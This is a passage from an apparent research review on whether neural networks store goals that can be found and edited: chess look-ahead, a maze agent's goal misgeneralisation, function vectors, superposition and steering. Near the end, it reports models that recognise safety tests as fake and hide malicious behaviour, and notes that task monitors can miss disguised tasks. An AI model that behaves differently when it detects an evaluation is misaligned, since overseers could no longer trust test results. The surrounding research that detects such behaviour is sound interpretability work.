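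To test this, Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower p from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect of any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

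They also found attention heads that connect squares between which a knight, bishop or rook can move. These heads contain a little of what a world model of chess needs. When they used these heads to block information about the third move's consequences, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

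Their study followed a single line of play, so it couldn't show that the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that disrupting the squares of one good line often made the network choose another. Cruz also used a probe to find information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe was much less accurate at that distance. The mechanism varied with the position. The attention head that mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved was less important in other puzzles. The network's look-ahead therefore looks less like one general routine than the Sokoban agent's planner does.

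The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The same tests for look-ahead gave similar results in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead had not failed. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering against this preference recovered the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

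This makes it hard to say what the network's objective is. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the position after each of the two moves, the estimate was higher for the right move in 97 per cent of the puzzles. The estimate looks like an objective because it ranks outcomes, yet it doesn't determine what the network plays when the tree search is off. The move comes from a separate output, so rewriting the final part that computes the estimate would not change the move. A heuristic about safe play, probably sound in most positions, seems to override the look-ahead.

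### Goal misgeneralisation in a maze

Goal misgeneralisation can occur when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. In a well-known example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so an agent would have done well either by going to the cheese or by searching that corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the trained agent sometimes ignored it and headed towards the corner. It could still navigate unfamiliar mazes, so the problem was its choice of destination.

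In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this agent, a network with 3.5 million weights. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Using three distances in each maze, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps. An agent that chose by path length would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the approach.

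About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one activation out of 32,768 often made the agent go to the corresponding place in the maze and ignore the real cheese.

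Editing the network's channels only partly succeeded in steering the agent to a chosen square. The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to that square. In 13×13 mazes it averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. An agent with a 0.695 chance of making each right move would complete a ten-step path without an error or a pause only about 2.6 per cent of the time, although it could recover from a mistake. Squares far from the usual route to the top right were harder to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also encode its position.

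Mini and colleagues describe these channels as retargetable representations of a goal, but they could equally represent the network's estimate of where the cheese is. Raising an activation may make the network respond as if there were cheese in the new place, while its tendency to approach cheese stays the same. Either description fits the redirected journeys. But if the channels only record a location, changing them could not make the agent avoid cheese or look for something it had never learned to approach.

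Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the agent pursues each goal. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved much as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. If each vector controlled the strength of a goal, one would expect it to work in both directions.

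### Goal weights in Craftax

The task hardly varies in Sokoban and the maze. Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, rewards an agent for many different achievements, which require it to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Bush's blog post *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to redirect a Craftax agent. The attempt was inspired by John Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps.

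The first attempt used linear probes to look for the agent's current goal. The probes were accurate, but probes on the raw observation were just as accurate, because the agent's surroundings and possessions often make the next step obvious. Steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals. The experiment found no sign of a stored goal, though linear probes for goals that a researcher has chosen in advance could miss one stored in some other form.

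The second attempt changed the agent's weights. The experimenters trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. They then took the weights that had changed most in each copy and put them into the original agent. Moving 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the retrained copy at the new task.

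This shows that a small edit can change what the agent pursues, but not that those weights stored its goals beforehand. The extra training included a heavy L1 penalty on changes to the weights, which itself favours changing only a few of them. As with the edits to facts in GPT-J, an edit may work somewhere other than where the network stored the original information.

*Searching for Goals* similarly cautions that the new weights may strengthen habits the agent already had, such as attacking nearby cows. Each set of weights served one goal, and nearly all the goals were things the agent had already learned to do because they were useful in the normal game. There was no common set of weights that could be set to an arbitrary goal, and no sign of long-range planning.

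### Search without a goal that can be set at will

The four agents compare as follows.

| Agent | World model | Search | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Partly localised, in the kernels that extend plans | Localised; plans recoverable and editable; retargetable to new target positions | Not shown to be separate from the search |
| Chess | Some piece movements localised in attention heads | Future moves recoverable and partly localised | No single objective found; a preference for safe play is partly editable |
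| Maze | Only the position of the cheese, which is recoverable, editable and partly localised | Not tested | Partly retargetable to other places, perhaps through a false belief |
| Craftax | Not tested | No sign of long-range planning | Not recoverable beyond the observation; editable for particular goals by changing weights |

The best evidence of learned search comes from the Sokoban and chess agents, which were each trained on a single kind of goal. Their search works across the variation in their training, such as different positions of boxes, targets and pieces, but nobody has shown that it can be used for a different kind of goal. Finding a planner inside a network therefore doesn't show that the network also has an objective that someone could replace.

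The Craftax result is weak evidence against Wentworth's argument that a system with many subgoals will develop one search routine for all of them. The agent was small and may have managed well enough with habits. A better test would use a much more capable agent whose tasks varied widely and required long plans. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents based on large language models might be easier to redirect, because their training text covers almost any goal someone might want them to pursue.

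## Task vectors and function vectors in language models

A user can give a language model a new task by changing the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable model continues with "light". If the examples instead pair English words with French ones, it continues with a French word. The prompt acts as a goal input that can specify almost any task people can describe or illustrate.

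People disagree about what this implies. A model might have general machinery for pursuing whatever goal the text specifies, or it might have learned many separate procedures, with the prompt only selecting which one to use.

Researchers have therefore studied how models represent prompts internally. The term *task vector* has two meanings in this work. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the difference between two sets of weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses it for a list of activations that summarises the examples in a prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) identifies a similar summary in the output of a few attention heads and calls it a *function vector*.

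### A summary of the examples

Hendel and colleagues asked whether a model first works out the task from the examples in its prompt and then applies it to a new word. This is hard to test in an ordinary run, because every layer can attend to the examples, so they used two runs. The first prompt contained examples and a dummy word, as in "hot → cold, up → down, big →", and they recorded the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer. The second prompt was only "dark →", and they replaced the activations at its arrow with the recorded ones. If the model then answers "light", the recorded activations must have carried the task, because the second prompt contained no examples. Those activations can't have carried the answer itself, because "dark" wasn't in the first prompt.

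Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this method kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models had with examples, compared with only 10 to 20 per cent without examples or a vector. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another, and the vector usually overrode the examples. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 77 and 78 per cent of the time.

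### Extracting a function vector for antonyms

Todd and colleagues traced the task to particular attention heads. For antonyms in GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect prompts that list words with their opposites and end with a new word. Keep those the model answers correctly.
2. Record each head's output at the end of every prompt and average it over the prompts.
3. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → down, up → cold", so that they no longer show what the task is.
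4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 2, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect is 0.06.
5. Do this for every head, on many prompts and tasks, and choose the ten heads with the largest average effect.
6. Add up the antonym averages of those ten heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

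To use the vector, someone adds it to the activations about a third of the way through the network while the model reads a prompt without examples. GPT-J rarely gives an antonym after 'The word "x", means', but with the vector it did so in 55.2 per cent of cases. Across six tasks, its accuracy on single words without examples rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. (These figures cover only words that the model gets right when it has ten examples.)

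Adding the vector in the last layers has little effect, so it probably works by triggering computations in the layers that follow it, rather than by containing the answers. It also carries more information than a list of likely output words. When Todd and colleagues replaced the antonym vector with one that favoured the same 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent. They compare function vectors to references in a computer program, which let one part of the program call a procedure stored elsewhere.

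So the current task can be recovered, can be edited separately, and is at least partly localised. A reference to a stored procedure would have all three properties, even in a model that could only carry out its stored procedures.

### Mappings that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that the kind of task vector Hendel described works like a single example made by blending the examples in the prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention and conjecture that it also holds for real language models.

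From a single example, the simplified model can infer only a matrix W of rank one, so all of W's outputs lie on one line through zero. Suppose W should turn x into y and y into x. Both are outputs, so they lie on the same line, and y = cx for some number c. Then Wy = cWx = cy = c²x. This has to equal x, so c is 1 or −1. One vector can therefore handle a two-way mapping only if y equals x or −x.

Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with tasks that require mapping in both directions, such as converting lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

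| Task | Examples, one way | Vector, one way | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters and capitals | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |
| English and French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100 | 98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83 | 73 |

The result is clearest for letters, where the model makes no mistakes with examples but is close to guessing with the vector. With the vector, it usually picks the right letter but not the right case. The theory predicts that copying and antonyms will be exceptions. They would also be exceptions if vectors selected stored procedures, because "give the opposite" is one familiar procedure that works in both directions, while capitalising and lowercasing are two separate procedures.

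Using several vectors works slightly better than using one. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B got 67.2 per cent of two-way tasks right. Using one vector raised this to 70.4 per cent, and using a separate vector at every arrow raised it to 72.5 per cent.

### Whether vectors compose

If each vector only selected one stored procedure, adding and subtracting vectors should produce nothing useful. Todd and colleagues tested this with lists of words. They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first country, and combined them as

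last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy.

For a list that ends with France, the resulting vector should make the model answer "Paris". With this vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital for 60 per cent of lists, compared with 32 per cent when it had ten examples and 15 per cent with a vector extracted directly from such examples. But the same method produced the antonym of the last word in only 7 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent with examples, and its French translation in 6 per cent, against 45 per cent with examples.

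The successes are evidence against a single switch, but two switches would be enough to explain them, one for which word to use and another for what to do with it. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports a different kind of combination, in which a model carries out several tasks from its prompt at the same time. A model's "current task" therefore need not be a single value.

### Instructions and examples

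The instruction "Give the opposite of each word" and a list of antonym pairs specify the same task. If a model stored its current task in one place, both prompts should produce the same representation there. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 50 tasks by extracting function vectors from both written instructions and examples.

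The vectors from instructions worked, raising accuracy without a prompt from below 20 to above 50 per cent in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads. The two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their 20 most influential heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. The influence of instructions was also spread more thinly across heads. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice helped about as much in some models, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

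*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares open-ended with multiple-choice prompts. It looks for attention heads that make the model perform a task and heads whose activity reflects the concept involved, whatever the format. The two sets lie in similar layers but barely overlap. A model may therefore contain a description of its task that doesn't depend on the prompt's phrasing, while other heads trigger the task. Someone who monitored only the description could misjudge what the model was about to do. Davidson and colleagues also expect tasks to be hard to monitor across different forms of prompt, particularly if someone disguises the task.

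The reliability of these vectors also varies between models. On Todd and colleagues' six tasks, function vectors raised accuracy to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 70B, far higher than in the much smaller GPT-J. The vectors that Davidson and colleagues took from instructions helped a model with 1 billion weights less than they helped larger ones. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they worked poorly at the standard layer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it works nearly as well as the examples and better than a prompt without them. By that standard, only some models have a vector for a given task.

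### Adding and subtracting weights

An inserted activation changes one run of the model. The vectors of Ilharco and colleagues change the model itself. They fine-tune a model on a task, which means training it further, and subtract the old weights from the new ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original).

They then add τ to a model's weights, or subtract it, after multiplying it by a number that they choose by testing.

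"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" reports an experiment to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. A copy of the model was first trained on toxic comments until 57 per cent of its output was toxic. The task vector is the change in the weights from this training. Subtracting it from the original model's weights reduced toxic output from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Training the original model directly to make toxic text less likely removed all toxic output but ruined its predictions of ordinary text.

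Vectors for different tasks can also be added to the same model. In tests with eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or satellite photographs, models with two of the vectors added kept an average of 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of separately trained models. The best model with all eight kept 91.2 per cent. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) explains that this works only if different directions in the weights control different tasks. For example, suppose one task requires raising the first of two weights by 3, and another requires lowering the second by 2. Adding both vectors makes both changes in full. If the tasks instead required changing the first weight in opposite directions, the changes would at least partly cancel out.

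These results are good evidence that skills can be edited separately in the weights, but weaker evidence that each skill is localised, because a weight difference normally covers the whole network. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) produces more localised vectors by limiting what fine-tuning can change. As with the L1 penalty in the Craftax experiment, the result is better evidence of where a skill can be stored than of where ordinary training would store it.

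It is also unclear whether subtraction removes a tendency or an ability. When Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the vectors for eight image tasks one at a time, a large image model's average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. The model became worse at recognising the images, so we can't say that subtraction changed its goal and left its knowledge intact. GPT-2 may have become either less inclined or less able to write toxic text, and we can't tell which by counting its toxic outputs.

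### A workspace that many operations use

Csordás and colleagues suspected that small networks may fail to reuse an adder because they can't put different numbers into a common form for it to add. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that large models have something like this common form. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents the paper to a wider audience. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a small store of information that many processes in the brain can read.

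The researchers looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, whether now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

which is the average effect that a small change to the activations h at position t has on the last layer's activations at the same or a later position t′. Averaging over a thousand texts leaves only effects that don't depend on one context. Combined with the model's output weights, J gives a direction in the activations for every word in the vocabulary. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the strongest direction in several layers was the one for "orange".

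Many operations can use the same direction. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model while it completed sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

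Another test changed a plan. The prompt contained a series of choices between A and B, a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch. Swapping the directions related to "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choice in both cases. This is closer to editing an objective than changing France to China is, but the swap changed a decision that followed from the prompt and left in place whatever led the model to repeat choices that made it happy.

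Deleting the strongest directions from the workspace barely changed the model's performance on simple classification and multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Its performance on mathematics fell less when it could write out its reasoning, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Much of a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it must also have had the information in another form, which it used to write. If a goal worked the same way, changing the workspace could change the model's answers about the goal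 without changing its behaviour.

### From the current task to lasting dispositions

A function vector for antonyms specifies which output goes with which input. It doesn't rank outcomes, and the model can follow it without a plan. By contrast, a model asked to reduce the number of complaints in a building is expected to compare possible results and perhaps to work for hours. Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with answers of one token (a word or part of one), and they warn that harder tasks may need more than one vector.

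A model might not need to store the goal of a long task in its activations, because the instruction normally stays in the text and the model can work out its task again before each word. An inserted vector does not persist in this way, so Todd and colleagues added the function vector again at every word to keep GPT-J on a task for several words. The text may therefore be the closest thing to a memory slot for the goal, and anyone can edit it without knowing how the network works.

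The tendency to do what the text asks is in the weights, as in other agents with a goal input, and training can strengthen it. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 2, released at successive stages of training. Vectors from instructions worked better after the model had trained on examples of good answers, and better still after training on people's preferences between answers. Vectors from examples already worked in the base version. We can therefore use a vector from an instruction to identify which task a model is about to do, but not what else the later training has made it inclined to do.

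Such inclinations can also stay hidden. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that models sometimes have words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace during safety tests, and that deleting these words can bring out malicious behaviour that the tests had not revealed. The prompt stayed the same, so the task alone did not determine the model's behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the workspace contained "secretly" and "trick". These words are signs of a disposition, but they don't show that the model ranks outcomes by how much harm they do.

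The researchers also tried to create a good disposition by training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in its workspace. Deleting the concepts the training had added largely reversed the improvement. In this case, a lasting disposition seems to work by bringing certain concepts into the workspace when they are relevant. Deleting those concepts during one run doesn't change the weights that produce them, so the disposition returns in the next run.

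## Superposition and entangled representations

Researchers can find tasks, countries and single words inside a language model as directions in its activations, but they rarely find a unit that represents only one thing. One likely reason is that models track far more concepts than they have activations in a layer. GPT-3, for example, has 12,288 activations per layer for each position in the text. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share units and interfere slightly with one another. A goal stored this way has no units of its own, but researchers might still be able to change it separately.

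### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a tiny network. Its input x is a list of five features, each of which is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into two numbers, Wx, and then reconstruct it. The output is

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of five constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, which is the direction for one feature.

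The arrangement of the arrows depends on how often the features are active. When they are usually active, the two features that matter most in the loss get arrows at right angles, and the network does not represent the other three. When each feature is zero 80 per cent of the time, four features get arrows, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, all five get arrows, which form a pentagon.

Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon are 72° apart. Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. The entries of WᵀWx are then the cosines of the angles between the first arrow and each of the five: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative entries to 0, but the two neighbouring features still come out as 0.31 even though they are inactive, an error called interference. Setting b to −0.31 removes the interference, but it also sets any feature with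 a value below 0.31 to 0.

Interference is much worse when several features are active together. If the first and third both have a value of 1, the result is only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them, but 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 for the second, which is inactive. Rare features are seldom active together. When each of the five is active 10 per cent of the time, two or more are active at once in only 8 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent when each is active half the time.

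### Why capable models share dimensions

A capable language model has to represent a huge number of concepts, and any one passage of text involves very few of them. Under these conditions, the model benefits when concepts share dimensions. A model that gave every concept its own dimension would have to leave out the rarer ones, and its predictions would be less accurate.

Features that share dimensions also interfere less in a wide network. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when a toy model represents all its features with overlaps, the squared overlap between two directions is inversely proportional to the width. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a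 typical overlap would be about 1/√12,288, or 0.009, compared with 0.31 in the pentagon.

Their model predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/width, an exponent of 1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in real language models, but cautions that this doesn't identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. The total interference also depends on how many features are active. With 100 active at once, it would typically be ten times as large, or about 0.09. If larger models keep more features active, they gain less from their width than the overlaps alone suggest.

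### A goal without units of its own

If a network stores its destination in superposition, switching off all the units that carry the destination would damage many other features too. But the destination could still have its own direction, and an edit along that direction would change other features only in proportion to their overlap with it. At an overlap of 0.009, the network might filter out the change completely. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that in the toy model, removing the columns of W for inactive features has little effect on the output, although all the columns share the same two dimensions.

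*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, by which two directions are entangled unless they are exactly at right angles. Every network in superposition is entangled in this sense. But an engineer who knows the directions can correct for the overlaps. In a space with 12,288 dimensions, there is normally an edit that changes one feature and leaves thousands of other chosen features exactly as they were. (In the pentagon's two dimensions, an edit can protect only one.)

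Because of superposition, we shouldn't expect a network to represent its goal in a dedicated set of neurons, but the goal could still be separable. Separating it would be harder if the network used the same mechanisms to work out facts and to choose between outcomes, or if it had no single representation of its goal.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce networks of roughly this kind. They call a representation *fractured* if the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, and *entangled* if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. The opposite, and their ideal, is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate.

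Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the parents of each new generation. A small network draws each image, taking a pixel's position as input and returning its colour. One line of descent led to an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same design by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Because pixel positions are the only inputs, the picture shows each network's output for every input.

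The two networks are very different internally. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. Separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing one weight opens the mouth, while changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network has almost no symmetry before its output layer, and changing any of its weights distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

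The trained network might have tidy features along directions other than its units, as we would expect under superposition. To test this, Kumar and colleagues also examined the main directions of variation in the activations and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways. This makes hidden tidy features less plausible, though it doesn't rule out some more complicated code.

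Kumar and colleagues think superposition is probably a consequence of fracture and entanglement. The pentagon suggests that it need not be, because the toy network has exactly one direction for each feature and so is in superposition without being fractured.

A bigger problem is that training on one picture doesn't push a network to learn that skulls are symmetrical or that mouths open. The bred network inherited its symmetry from ancestors whose images looked nothing like skulls. The experiment shows that identical behaviour can come from organised or disorganised representations, but it doesn't show which to expect from training on trillions of words. Kumar and colleagues suggest training networks on more and more skulls to see whether the networks' representations become unified.

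Their evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong all three times for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have acquired a single procedure for adding, or may have kept several and covered more cases.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, devised a test for comparing networks with equal outputs. One task is the function y = |x|. A hand-built network can compute it as k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, so a single weight, k, sets the slope on both sides of zero. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a different slope and back, using only positive x, and then measured the error for negative x. The hand-built networks forgot much less than networks trained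 from scratch, and the Picbreeder networks did better in a similar test on images. But when the new slope was too far from the old one, training broke even the hand-built network.

The same test would help show how an agent stores its goal. If it stores its destination once, retraining it to go to cell 12 instead of cell 73 from half the cells in the building should redirect it from the other half too. If it stores a separate copy for each part of the building, it will keep going to cell 73 from the cells where it wasn't retrained, or get lost.

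Lehman and Stanley also reduced forgetting by training new networks to copy the representations of tidy ones, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra loss that rewards regular patterns of activation. Gradient descent can therefore produce tidier networks, but in these cases the pressure comes from something researchers added to the task, as it does with the connection penalties that make networks modular.

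### A lookup table of circuits

A forum post from March 2026, *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, applies a similar idea to whole language models. It describes a model as a huge collection of short computations, or circuits, stored in superposition. They are shallow because the model has a fixed number of layers, and some equally shallow process selects which ones run. Unlike the rows of an ordinary lookup table, the circuits can use one another's outputs.

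The post tries to explain why the models of early 2026 were so capable without seeming to pursue goals relentlessly. In its author's experience, these models tend to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a new plan. Their misbehaviour also looked opportunistic, as if it were another strategy to try. If this view is right, there may be no objective to find, only circuits that each do something sensible in their own situation. Developers could then make a model safe by finding and removing the bad circuits.

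The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. A trillion 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits, so near that upper limit there would be about 0.016 bits per circuit, and the circuits would have to share almost everything. Removing one without affecting the rest could then be very difficult. With far fewer circuits, the problem would be smaller.

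Most of the objections in the comments concern what the circuits can do together. One commenter compares them to logic gates, which are individually trivial but can form any program. Another says human thoughts also come from rather clumsy mechanisms and still add up to impressive work. The author admits that long written reasoning might make the whole picture irrelevant. This is a large concession, because a planner and an objective could exist in the written reasoning even if every circuit beneath it were a heuristic.

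*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) has a similar name but makes a different claim, that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. Someone could test this claim from behaviour alone, and the results would be little evidence about how the model stores its goals.

### Side effects of steering

Steering experiments test more directly whether one thing in a language model can change without the rest. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking the initiative and refusing harmful requests, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They steered each behaviour using the difference between the average activations on prompts that express it and on prompts that suppress it. They tried several steering strengths, and another model scored every answer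 from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Overlap between directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these effects. Many effects were also asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't explain opposite effects like these, which must arise from what later layers do with the change.

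However, changing a goal can have side effects on behaviour even when the machinery is not entangled. If the map agent's memory slot is changed from 73 to 12, the agent will go north more often, use different corridors and perhaps stop passing the canteen, although its goal is completely separate from its map. In the language models, a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects. A model that writes less will naturally explain less. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern, so it explains only part of the side effects.

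Steering was also imprecise in other studies. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods, and all of them substantially changed behaviours they were not aimed at. For example, removing the direction for refusing harmful requests often affected the models' moral judgments. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that no method of steering activations had a better overall balance of intended and unintended effects than putting the request in the prompt. The models could evidently produce the behaviour more cleanly when prompted than when steered, so some of the side effects may come from crude edits.

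The precision of steering also varies between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares the function vector for a task with other directions of the same size. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82, and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, while three comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. When the labels were reassigned to different answers, the models adapted without steering, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match. The vector apparently pushed the models towards particular outputs, since a change of goal should have led them to use the new labels.

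### Shared storage or shared computation

The following observations would help distinguish a goal that only shares dimensions with other features from one that is entangled with the rest of the computation.

| Observation | Goal shares only dimensions | Goal is fractured or entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of an edit | Match the overlaps between directions | Differ from the overlaps, and may be lopsided |
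| An edit corrected for overlaps | Leaves other features nearly unchanged | Still disturbs them |
| One edit in many situations | Redirects the system in all of them | Works in some and fails in others |
| Retraining in a few situations | Changes the goal everywhere | Changes it only there, or causes errors elsewhere |
| Knowledge and skills after the edit | Intact | Damaged |

The results of Ong and colleagues fit the right-hand column of the first row, and they cite earlier work in which making steering directions orthogonal did not eliminate interference. The last row matters most, because a real change of goal should alter much of the system's behaviour but not its knowledge. Suitable measures already exist for simpler concepts. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) measures leakage, which is how much of a concept remains after someone tries to erase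 it, and interference, which is how much the erasure damages other concepts. Nobody in these studies applied such measures to a standing objective, and doing so would be hard without first finding that objective in the network.

### Whether scale reduces entanglement

Several comparisons suggest that larger models have less entangled representations. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that information about neighbouring words was more disentangled in the larger models of the Pythia family of language models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2 27B has a mechanism for working out an unstated intermediate concept, and that the 2B model has only a weak and noisy version of it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts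 in Pythia models rose with size from 5 to 9 out of 23, but levelled off after 2.8 billion weights.

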